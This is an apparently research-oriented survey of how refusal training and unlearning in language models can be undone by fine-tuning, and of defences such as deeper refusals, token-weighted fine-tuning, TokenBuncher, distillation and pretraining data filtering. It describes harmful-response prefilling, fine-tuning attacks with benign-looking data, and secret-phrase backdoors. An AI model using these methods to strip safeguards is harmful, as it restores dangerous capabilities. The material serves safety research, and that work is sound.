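| Twists suppressed, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
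| Twists suppressed, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| No twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Leaving twists out of the pretraining data made the model learn them more slowly, but it still learned them. Twists are a general feature of stories, so a model can learn to write one from examples and its knowledge of other stories, but hazardous facts may be harder to learn this way. Fine-tuning can quickly restore knowledge that developers have suppressed by unlearning.

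### Refusals in the first few tokens

Counting letters is a long way from declining a request, but there is related evidence from models with real refusal training. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured where in a response refusal training has its effect. They took harmful requests with harmful answers already written and had both a refusal-trained model and its base model read each answer token by token. At every position $k$ they computed the KL divergence between the two models' predictions for the next token:

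$$D_k = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the request and $y_{<k}$ is the part of the harmful answer before position $k$. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Once a harmful answer had begun, the refusal-trained model continued it much as the base model would.

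Two further experiments support this reading. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to harmful requests with one of two stock refusal phrases. When the researchers started the base model's response with such a phrase, its rate of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to as little as 2.1%, even though that model had no refusal training. It had already learned from pretraining how a refusal continues. When they started the chat model's response with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it responded harmfully 42.1% of the time.

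Qi and colleagues trace this shallowness to the training data. People who write example refusals don't write ones that begin by complying and then stop. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with an apology almost never produces a harmful beginning, so it gets no penalty for what it would write next. Refusal training therefore barely covers the state in which a harmful answer has already begun, and in that state the model behaves as it did before that training.

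Fine-tuning on harmful examples reverses safety training mainly in the first few tokens of a response, where safety training had changed the model's behavior most. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, these tokens had the largest errors and caused the largest updates to the model. The rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

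### Why the way back is short

For example, suppose a harmful answer has an opening and three later parts. The table gives made-up probabilities that a model writes each part once it has written the earlier ones.

| Model (invented figures) | Opening | Each later part | Whole answer | Whole answer with the opening back at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Ordinary refusal training | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.00007 | 0.44 |
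| Deeper refusal training | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.0000001 | 0.0006 |
| Knowledge missing | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.0000006 | 0.0000006 |

With ordinary refusal training, the model gives the whole answer about once in 14,000 attempts. If the only alternative to the harmful opening is a refusal, the KL divergence from the base model is 0.92 nats at the opening and zero at every later part, so restoring the opening's probability restores the whole answer. In the last row, the model doesn't refuse but lacks the knowledge to answer, so changing the opening doesn't help.

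Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations acts mostly on the opening of the response, because it pushes hardest on the least likely tokens. Here the push (one minus the probability) is 0.9999 for the opening and 0.1 for each later part. The same few opening words can also begin an answer to almost any request, which may be why ten examples are enough to change a model's response to hundreds of other requests.

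Reinforcement learning would be slow if only one attempt in 14,000 succeeded, but real refusal training is less uniform than in the invented example. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave harmful responses to 5.8% of requests, or about one in 17, before any attack. Qwen2-7B produced the film line less often than that before training raised its rate to almost 100%. The attacks also used graded rewards, so a partly compliant answer received some reward. A model that learns to comply with borderline requests can then use the same opening on requests it had always refused.

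### Making refusals deeper

If refusals are shallow, a developer can try to deepen them. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which a response begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal, plus ordinary instructions to keep the model useful. When a response was started with five harmful tokens, this training cut the rate of harmful responses from 42.1% to 2.8%. With 40 tokens, the rate fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that teaching refusals in stages also deepens them. Its measure of how strongly a model suppresses unsafe text rose from 3.3 to 9.0 between the 20th and the 100th token, and the model better resisted harmful openings supplied by a user.

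Such training can use a signal already in the model, because a model's internal activity can indicate that a text is harmful even while the model is writing it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that this signal becomes clearer as a harmful response gets longer, when read at the tokens that mark the start of the model's turn.

Qi and colleagues' deeper model was still vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning, however, although it often gave fewer harmful responses than the original. The invented figures suggest why. Deeper training raises the average number of attempts needed to sample the answer from 14,000 to 10 million, a factor of about 700. But the KL divergence required to always give the answer, $\ln(1/p)$, rises only from 9.5 to 16.1 nats. Depth therefore hinders someone who samples much more than someone who fine-tunes on complete demonstrations, which raise the probability of every part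 of the answer at once.

### What a provider can screen or restrict

A company that runs the fine-tuning can inspect the customer's data. In Qi and colleagues' 2023 tests, GPT-4 flagged all of 100 harmful answers, but three standard moderation tools flagged between 17% and 27% of them, and OpenAI's screening of fine-tuning data stopped none. The researchers also wrote ten examples with nothing explicitly harmful in them. These passed every check, including GPT-4's, yet fine-tuning on them raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful-response rate from 0% to 87.3%.

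The provider can also mix refusals into the customer's data. Adding 100 refusals to 100 harmful examples lowered the rate of harmful responses after fine-tuning from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the 1.8% before fine-tuning. Testing the fine-tuned model catches some of the remaining harmful behavior, but a customer can train a model to give harmful responses only when a request contains a secret phrase. One such model gave harmful responses to 4.2% of ordinary test requests and 63.3% of those with the phrase.

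A stronger measure is to change the training procedure. Qi and colleagues (2024) limit how far fine-tuning can move the first five tokens. They multiply the usual update for each token by a weight

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\beta_t$ sets how strict the limit is. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes likelier than it was in the original model. Once a token is ten times as likely, the weight is 0.02 with the value of $\beta_t$ that they use for the second to fifth tokens, and 0.89 with the value for later tokens. Training on 100 harmful examples then gave Llama-2-7B-Chat a harmful-response rate of 4.6%, where ordinary training gave 88.9%. Honest customers lost little on two of three benign tasks,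 but Llama's accuracy in school mathematics rose only to 37.4% instead of 41.7%. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) similarly builds a preference for refusing into the fine-tuning objective.

A provider can't screen a customer's training answers for harm if the customer supplies only a reward function. *Bait*, by Huang and colleagues, proposes testing the reward function instead. The provider mixes some plainly harmful responses with the model's own and scores them all with the customer's reward function. If the harmful responses score higher on average, the provider reverses the reward so that training discourages them. A simulated customer who knew about the test and tried to evade it escaped detection at most about 30% of the time, and doing so corrupted the reward used for training.

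Providers can also limit access to fine-tuning. Since July 2, 2026, OpenAI has accepted new fine-tuning jobs only from organisations that had used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, though it doesn't describe this as a safety measure in its notice. None of these controls applies to someone who has downloaded a model's weights.

### Protection built into the weights

Open-weight models need protection that persists in their weights. Feng and colleagues designed TokenBuncher to protect specifically against reinforcement learning. It reduces coverage by training the model to give nearly the same safe response every time it receives a harmful request. They prove that the size of a policy-gradient update is at most proportional to the square root of the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its responses are. If every response is the same, they all earn the same reward, and the policy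 doesn't change.

When entropy was lowered directly, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still gave harmful responses to 42.5% of requests after a reinforcement learning attack, because its responses to some unfamiliar requests remained varied. The full method uses reinforcement learning to find and suppress such cases. It also adds noise to the model's unlikely tokens, so that an attack that makes them more likely produces gibberish. The method lowered harmful scores after attacks by 52.4% on average, compared with 6.4% for earlier defences, and reduced performance on benign tasks by 0.3%. Fine-tuning on demonstrations first can restore the missing variety, so for that case Feng and colleagues combine their method with a defence against supervised training.

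Defences against supervised training have a poor record. Hossain and colleagues tested seven of them on three models and found that none withstood full-strength attacks while keeping the model useful. TAR, one of the better-known defences, lowered average harmfulness on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two models. A version of Llama released by TAR's developers did somewhat better in the worst case, but it scored 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model.

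Some defences helped against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. A defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 after Hossain and colleagues tuned it for this attack. Against the strong attack, both defences tuned this way still left harmfulness scores of at least 0.82. Such protection could reduce accidental damage from a customer's mixed data, but a determined attacker would train for longer. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, who found that developers of these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers find that the best defences resist several hundred.

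The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls risk mitigation for open-weight models immature and cites evidence that filtering harmful topics from pretraining data is more robust. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats curating training data as a way to make models resistant to tampering.

No theorem yet establishes how long a refusal must last under fine-tuning. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, asks how fast models forget safety constraints during continued fine-tuning and whether anyone can derive an upper bound on that rate. It lists this among questions with no known earlier work. The coverage theorems don't supply such a bound because they concern search by sampling, and someone fine-tuning on ten written examples can skip that search.

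## Why unlearned knowledge comes back under fine-tuning

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place. To remove the knowledge itself, a developer could delete the hazardous documents and pretrain again, but this requires sorting the entire corpus and paying for a second pretraining run. Unlearning costs less because the developer only trains the finished model a little further, until it no longer shows the selected knowledge. In most tests, a short fine-tuning run brings the knowledge back. If unlearning had removed it from the weights, a fine-tuner would be no better off than with a model that had never read the documents.

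### Scrambling a model's response to hazardous text

Most of this research uses the test from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, and the test has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge that is a precursor to, a component of, or closely related to something dangerous. Each has four options, so guessing gives about 25%. Experts held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on those as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable proxy for more sensitive knowledge.

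The same paper introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It works on activations, the numbers that a network computes at each layer as it reads a text. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{t \in \text{forget}} \left\| h(t) - c\,u \right\|^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{t \in \text{retain}} \left\| h(t) - h_0(t) \right\|^2$$

where $h(t)$ is the model's activation for token $t$ at one chosen layer, $h_0(t)$ is the original model's activation there, $u$ is a fixed random direction and $c$ sets how far to push. The first term applies to hazardous text, such as biology papers, and pulls the activations towards a meaningless target. The second applies to ordinary text from Wikipedia and holds the activations where they were, with $\alpha$ setting the balance. Later layers then receive noise when the model reads about a hazardous subject.

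An earlier version of the method steered the model's activations towards those produced by a prompt describing a novice. Li and colleagues later found that the direction made no difference and that the effect came from making the activations larger. The method does not locate or erase stored facts.

In the original experiments, RMU lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model, from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on cybersecurity. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. However, the model lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which are closely related to the targeted topics. When the researchers used RMU to remove knowledge of law, accuracy on jurisprudence questions, which they had meant to preserve, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%.

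The unlearned models did well against attacks that leave the weights unchanged. Simple classifiers trained to read the answers from a model's activations did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for adversarial prompts got hazardous answers from the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, but the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500. But when Li and colleagues fine-tuned an unlearned Mistral-7B on the cybersecurity text it was meant to forget, its performance on the cybersecurity questions recovered. They had designed RMU for companies that keep their weights private. These companies can apply unlearning after a customer's fine-tuning, just before deploying the model, whereas someone who downloads the weights can fine-tune after unlearning.

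### Telling hidden facts from newly taught ones

Retraining a model on the material it was meant to forget is an ambiguous test, because the model may simply be learning the material again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test without this problem. They begin with a definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question that nobody could work out from other knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let $\theta$ be the model's weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if

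$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the true answer had been 1949, the unlearned weights would not be predictably different.

To estimate this, Deeb and Roger collected facts that give no information about one another and divided them into five groups of 157. They unlearned all five groups, fine-tuned the model on four of them (628 facts) and tested it on the fifth. For example, training a model on the fact that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 can't teach it that Pac-Man came out in 1980. If the model answers the Pac-Man question correctly more often than chance, the answer must have been in its weights already. Training on the Juan Carlos fact can still bring back the Pac-Man fact, because unlearning suppressed both in the same way and reversing it for one may reverse it for the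 other.

The method depends on the facts being independent, and Deeb and Roger checked this with the birthdays of invented people. They took a model that had never seen the birthdays, trained it on four groups of them, and tested it on the fifth. Its best accuracy was 31.2%, near the 25% expected from guessing.

Deeb and Roger applied the test mainly to Llama 3 8B, with three unlearning methods: RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which raises the model's prediction error on the facts to forget while lowering it on other text. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on other material fell by no more than 5%. They report a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out group after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining.

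| Unlearning method | Facts learned in pretraining | Invented birthdays learned in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | over 88% | high |
| Gradient difference | over 88% | under 35% |
| Training on wrong answers | over 88% | under 35% |

The facts from pretraining included dates of historical events, academic questions and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. The recovery rate somewhat overstates the attacker's success, since guessing alone gives 25% accuracy. If the original model scores 60%, a recovery rate of 88% means an accuracy of about 53%, or roughly four fifths of the original's margin over guessing. For the birthdays, the same correction means that a rate under 35% reflects very little beyond guessing.

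Two of the methods therefore seem to have removed most of the knowledge learned in fine-tuning, but none removed much of the knowledge from pretraining. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallower changes, like the wrapper that Jain and colleagues found, which are easier to reverse. They tested only one set of fine-tuned facts, but the result is a reason for caution about any evaluation that teaches a model fictional facts and then shows that it can unlearn them. The birthday result was also sensitive to duplicate names in the dataset. In an early version, a few names appeared twice with different birthdays, and retraining recovered the information. After the researchers replaced the duplicates, retraining mostly failed to recover it.

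Retraining recovered the historical dates even when RMU was applied so strongly that accuracy on other material fell to 25%. In another experiment, the researchers made a model hide some people's birthdays while giving those of other people on the same list. Retraining raised its accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%.

A failure to recover facts would be weaker evidence than a success, because if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, exposing some might not expose the others. The test also needs facts that can't be guessed from one another, so it doesn't work for a skill such as programming.

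### How little training it takes

The retraining in that experiment went through 628 facts up to six times. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used much less fine-tuning in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and then attacked the resulting models in 11 ways, including several kinds of fine-tuning with at most 128 examples and 16 weight updates. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions for the best version from each of six methods. The fourth column shows the share of the lost accuracy that the strongest tampering attack restored, and the last column scores the model's conversation quality before any attack.

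| Method | After unlearning | After the strongest tampering | Share restored | Conversation (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 71% | – | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26% | 57% | 70% | 0.68 |
| ELM | 24% | 71% | 102% | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 66% | 91% | 0.76 |
| PB&J | 31% | 64% | 85% | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 67% | 93% | 0.13 |
| TAR | 28% | 36% | 19% | 0.12 |

Representation rerouting, also known as circuit breaking, had the best balance of forgetting and general ability before the fine-tuning attacks, but lost nearly all of its effect after them. Only TAR resisted the attacks, and that model could barely hold a conversation. The attacks trained on passages from biology papers, and for six of the eight methods, a single update on 64 passages raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points. That is very little training from which to learn the subject from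 scratch.

Fine-tuning on text related to the forgotten material can be enough to restore it. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a study of unlearning methods such as RMU, found that training on a small number of forgotten or related samples fully restored the knowledge, while training on unrelated Wikipedia text did not. Training on biology could also bring back some cybersecurity knowledge. However, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Fan and colleagues as evidence that fine-tuning on benign, unrelated tasks can accidentally undo unlearning.

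*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, from later in 2026, found the same weakness in standard methods. When compared under one fixed budget, the methods that looked best before the attack tended to allow the most recovery after it. Zephyr-7B unlearned with RMU regained 28 percentage points from near chance. Unlearning by gradient ascent damaged Zephyr so badly that its general accuracy was 26%. Retraining raised this to 55% and restored 17 points on the forgotten questions, but much of that gain came from repairing the damaged model. Deeb and Roger's main result avoids this problem because their unlearned models still worked well on other material.

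Some newer defences resist fine-tuning on small amounts of data. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a common unlearning method called NPO lowered Zephyr's accuracy on the biology questions to 26%, and retraining on 60 samples raised it to 63%. With an added defence, BECON, the same 60 samples raised accuracy only to 36%. This is evidence of protection only against a casual attacker, since a determined one could use far more data.

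### Why facts return together

Xiao and colleagues offer a possible explanation. They looked at the directions in which a model's activations vary from one text to another. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation, and many minor ones account for the rest. Unlearning mainly changed the activations along the dominant directions, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change. In a simplified model of training, they derive the share that retraining reverses along direction $k$ as

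$$R_k \approx 1 - e^{-a\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction, $T$ is the number of retraining steps and $a$ is a constant. Retraining long enough to reverse 90% of the change along one direction reverses only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

Different texts share the dominant directions, which would explain why training on one fact restores an unrelated one. It also suggests making the unlearning act on the minor directions. Xiao and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.1-8B, using Deeb and Roger's test. The table shows cybersecurity results for RMU and for MLP Breaking, which trains parts of the network to give outputs unrelated to their original ones. CIR removes the dominant directions from the weight updates, and MCU, the new method, removes them from the quantity that unlearning minimises.

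| Method | After unlearning | After retraining on other facts | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 60.4% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

The first three rows repeat Deeb and Roger's finding on a newer model. The last row shows a large improvement with almost no loss of general knowledge, but MCU did little by itself, and most of the gain came from CIR, an earlier method. The formula also implies that a fine-tuner can make up for low variance with more steps, although Xiao and colleagues argue that updates along minor directions partly cancel out across examples. These are the developers' own results, and outsiders have usually found defences of this kind weaker than their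 developers reported.

The unlearning methods that failed blocked access to the knowledge but left the coverage gained in pretraining in the model's weights. The unlearned model gives correct answers little more probability than chance, or writes gibberish, so someone who only samples from it may search for a long time for a correct answer. But a few fine-tuning updates can produce a model that covers the answers almost as well as the original, and the person fine-tuning it doesn't need to know those answers. Ordinarily, someone who fine-tunes on demonstrations has to supply the dangerous knowledge, but after unlearning they can train on the facts they have and recover the ones they lack.

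### Training a new network on the unlearned model's outputs

Fine-tuning can quickly restore unlearned knowledge even when a model's outputs almost exactly match those of a model that never had it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) pretrained one model of 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model until its predictions on both languages matched those of the English-only model almost exactly. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the originally bilingual model learned it much faster. They found the same result when they trained a model of 300 million parameters to forget multiplication and division.

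A third model started from random weights and learned to imitate the English-only model in the same way. It then learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. Training one network, the student, to reproduce the predictions of another, the teacher, is called distillation.

The difference comes from what the student's weights contain at the start. The bilingual model already held Korean, and training on outputs changes weights only until the outputs match. After that the gradient is close to zero, and nothing removes what is still stored. A network with random weights holds no Korean and can acquire only what its training signal conveys. In terms of Deeb and Roger's definition, if the student's only source of information about $Y$ is the teacher's outputs, then

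$$I(\text{student};\, Y) \le I(\text{teacher's outputs};\, Y)$$

A fact that the teacher holds in its weights but never reveals can't reach the student.

In practice a developer has no English-only model to copy, so Lee and colleagues used an ordinary unlearned model as the teacher. One of their unlearning methods trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens when it reads Korean. The model's prediction error on Korean rose from 3.5 nats per token to as much as 12.4, which is like going from an even choice among 32 tokens to one among about 240,000. A student can learn almost nothing about Korean from those predictions. Half of the distillation text was still Korean, so the inequality doesn't strictly apply, but the student was trained only to match the teacher's predictions for that text, not to predict the text itself.

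The distilled models resisted relearning much better than the unlearned ones, and in some cases nearly as well as models pretrained on filtered data. The attack, 500 training steps on about 8 million tokens of Korean, was fairly strong for models this small, and the researchers reported the worst result from ten learning rates. Resistance also depended on the quality of the teacher. In arithmetic, an RMU teacher still got 6.8% of the forbidden problems right and only 62% of the permitted ones, compared with 1.3% and 80% for the best method, and its student was less resistant.

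Distilling into a new network takes as many training steps as pretraining did. To reduce this, Lee and colleagues start the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 for an intact copy to 1 for a complete replacement. Distillation then repairs the damage. More damage makes the student more resistant but the repair longer. At the strongest settings, the student was as resistant as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and the process used 60% to 80% as much compute as that retraining. This is in addition to the compute for the original pretraining, so it is a serious expense for a large model. A developer who already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one would need to add only the unlearning step. The developer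 had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

The evidence is weaker for hazardous knowledge. Moderately damaging Gemma-2-2B and then repairing it by distillation made the biology and cybersecurity knowledge in WMDP harder to relearn, but the model's MMLU score fell by 4.88%, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. Korean and multiplication are also easier to separate from the knowledge a developer wants to keep than dangerous virology is from ordinary biology. A student that learns ordinary biology well from its teacher needs less further training to learn the dangerous part, as does a model pretrained on filtered text.

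## Language models pretrained without biothreat text

Unlearned knowledge comes back because the weights still hold it. A developer can avoid this by deleting hazardous documents before pretraining, so the model never learns from them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach by pretraining several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. Other public studies used models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had the same design and were trained on the same amount of text, and only the filtering differed. Filtering is therefore the likely cause of any large difference in how they responded to fine-tuning.

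### A keyword list and a classifier

The filter targets the kind of knowledge that WMDP's biology questions test. WMDP comes with 24,453 papers that contain such knowledge and 66,360 papers on general biology. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to extract technical terms from about 15,000 of the hazardous papers. They kept the terms that were relevant to biological risk and much more typical of those papers than of other biology. The final list has 6,178 terms, and the first stage of the filter flags any document that contains at least two of them. This stage flagged about 35 million (8.42%) of the 410 million web documents in the main corpus.

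The second stage is a classifier, a small language model that estimates the probability that a document is hazardous. It runs only on the flagged documents and returns the harmless ones to the corpus. A classifier trained only on scientific papers might miss the same facts in other forms, so the researchers also trained it on papers rewritten as lectures, articles and exams. A document stays out of the corpus if the classifier estimates that any part of it has more than about a 1% chance of being hazardous.

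Building the two-stage filter and running it on the whole corpus took 0.83% as much compute as training one model. The keyword search takes almost no compute, and the classifier processes less than a tenth of the corpus.

On a labelled test set, the keyword list caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of flagged documents were hazardous. The classifier repeated some of these errors, so both stages rejected documents such as a news story about oil prices during the Omicron wave and the Wikipedia article on a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short. O'Brien and colleagues accepted such mistakes in order to miss as little hazardous text as possible.

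Each model trained on 550 billion tokens in two phases. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion included a larger share of scientific papers and of questions with answers. The "strong" filter uses only the keyword list in both phases. The "weak" filter does the same in the first phase but lets the classifier restore documents in the second, so it removes 4.96% of that phase's documents instead of 9.36%.

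### Questions that a model can't guess

Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. Three other language models scored between 50% and 55% when shown the four answers but not the question. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the 405 questions that all three answered correctly this way, leaving 868.

The researchers also used a cloze format, in which the model never sees the answer options together. They separately computed the probability that the model gives each answer, adjusted for length, and counted the most likely answer as the model's choice. This format works for 1,076 of the original questions.

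The strongly filtered model got 49% of the guessable questions right but only 35% of the others, so without the cleaning, the test would have overstated its knowledge. The researchers also checked whether filtering had merely left the models unused to multiple-choice tests. After training on almost 100,000 multiple-choice questions, the unfiltered and weakly filtered models each gained about two percentage points, and the gap between them stayed the same.

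### Filtering compared with circuit breaking

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This method trains a finished model to keep its original activations on ordinary text and to make its activations on hazardous text orthogonal to the original ones, meaning that the two no longer overlap. Later layers then stop receiving the patterns from which they previously produced an answer. Circuit breaking only requires the activations to leave their original direction, whereas RMU pushes them toward a fixed target.

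A stronger version adds latent adversarial training, in which an optimiser searches for small changes to the activations that would bring back the suppressed answers, and the model learns to withstand them.

The research group EleutherAI pretrained and released the models. The table shows their scores before any fine-tuning, as listed on *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, EleutherAI's download page for the unfiltered model. The lenient filter uses both stages with a classifier threshold of 50%. General ability is the average score on four tests covering academic knowledge, physical common sense, reading comprehension and everyday reasoning.

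| Model | Web documents removed | Multiple choice | Cloze | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | none | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Lenient filter | 0.94% | 38.0% | 29.4% | 55.8% |
| Weak filter | 8.42% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 8.42% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Unfiltered, circuit breaking | none | 29.5% | 29.1% | 54.1% |
| Unfiltered, circuit breaking with adversarial training | none | 27.4% | 24.4% | 56.4% |
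| Weak filter, circuit breaking with adversarial training | 8.42% | 30.0% | 23.9% | 58.0% |

The models trained on weakly and strongly filtered data scored close to chance on the cloze test, but they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing on the multiple-choice questions. Knowledge of ordinary biology probably helps a model rule out some answers when it can see all four options. Circuit breaking lowered scores on these questions more than filtering did, so filtering had no clear advantage before fine-tuning.

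The lenient filter removed less than 1% of web documents but cut the margin over guessing on the cloze test by about 60%. Much of the relevant knowledge therefore came from a small set of documents that a classifier can identify with confidence. Eliminating the rest of the margin required removing about nine times as many documents, most of them probably harmless.

General ability hardly changed. The weak filter's higher average comes mainly from the reading test, where scores vary widely across the whole series of models, so it is poor evidence that filtering helps. The averages may also not reflect a loss of medical knowledge. The filter removed ordinary papers on hepatitis B and Crohn's disease, and the researchers left virology and medical genetics out of their test of harmless biology because these subjects overlap with WMDP. A virologist could therefore find the filtered models noticeably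 worse even if none of these scores fell.

### What fine-tuning restored

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on WMDP's hazardous papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. WMDP's questions were drawn from these papers, so they were close to ideal material for the attack. The longest such attack in the earlier studies they list ran for 3,000 steps.

The models with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small part of this training. The filtered models also improved but were still noticeably worse than the unfiltered one at the end, according to *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's summary of its own work. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering improved resistance more than tenfold over the best methods applied after pretraining.

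Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores on the biology questions. As in Deeb and Roger's test of unlearning, any recovery would have had to come from knowledge already in the weights. The absence of any recovery is the best evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge and weren't just failing to show it. It also means that a company adapting a filtered model to its own documents is unlikely to restore the hazardous knowledge by accident.

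In the conference version of *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested fine-tuning on documents the filter had removed, using the 80,000 that the classifier rated most hazardous. For the same number of tokens, these documents restored less biothreat knowledge than WMDP's papers did, especially on the cloze test. The researchers expect the difference to shrink for someone who has all the removed text.

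### Resistance as a matter of cost

The full attack took 17 hours on two GPUs, or 34 GPU-hours, which is about 0.2% of the roughly 15,600 GPU-hours it took to pretrain one of the models. Almost anyone who can fine-tune a model could run it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone able to run 100 fine-tuning steps could run thousands more at little extra expense.

EleutherAI expects good fine-tuning data to be hard to obtain. WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and they cover only a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Collecting truly hazardous material would take more expertise. EleutherAI therefore uses the term "tamper resistance" instead of "robustness". It doesn't expect filtering to survive unlimited fine-tuning on good data, but hopes it will hold against people who have little of that data.

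Fine-tuning data matter much more when the pretraining corpus has been filtered, because they have to cover whatever the filter removed. When a model has learned the material and then undergone refusal training or unlearning, a few fine-tuning examples can bring back answers that the examples themselves don't contain.

Suppose a task requires ten facts and a filtered model produces each with probability 1/100. It then completes the task about once in $10^{20}$ attempts. If fine-tuning teaches the model six of the facts perfectly, the rate rises only to $(1/100)^4$, or one in 100 million. Training an unlearned model on the same six facts would probably restore most of the other four. A filtered model can therefore regain much of its score on separate questions and still be far from completing a task that needs all the answers at once.

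The filtered models still had the grammar, the vocabulary and much of the ordinary biology on which the hazardous facts depend, so the attack could raise scores with less than a thousandth as much text as pretraining. Filtering also leaves in place any step of a harmful procedure that has a common harmless use, such as a standard laboratory technique. Removing those steps too would make the model of little use to biologists.

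### Facts supplied in the prompt

A user can also make up for a model's missing knowledge without training it, by putting the information in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had another language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of WMDP's hazardous papers. They asked each question twice, once alone and once with the abstract that contained the answer. The filtered model did little better than guessing when it saw only the question, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when it also had the abstract.

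Filtering reduces coverage by lowering $\pi(y \mid x)$, the probability of answer $y$ to question $x$. It has much less effect on $\pi(y \mid x, z)$, the probability when the prompt also contains a passage $z$ that gives the answer. That probability depends mostly on reading comprehension, which a model learns from the whole corpus, so a filter aimed at one subject could not remove it.

This weakness matters more as models search the web for themselves. O'Brien and colleagues reply that people who can find the right passage could read it without a model's help, so the model adds little. This is convincing for a single fact in a clear abstract, but less so for a beginner who needs a model to explain twenty technical papers and work out how they fit together.

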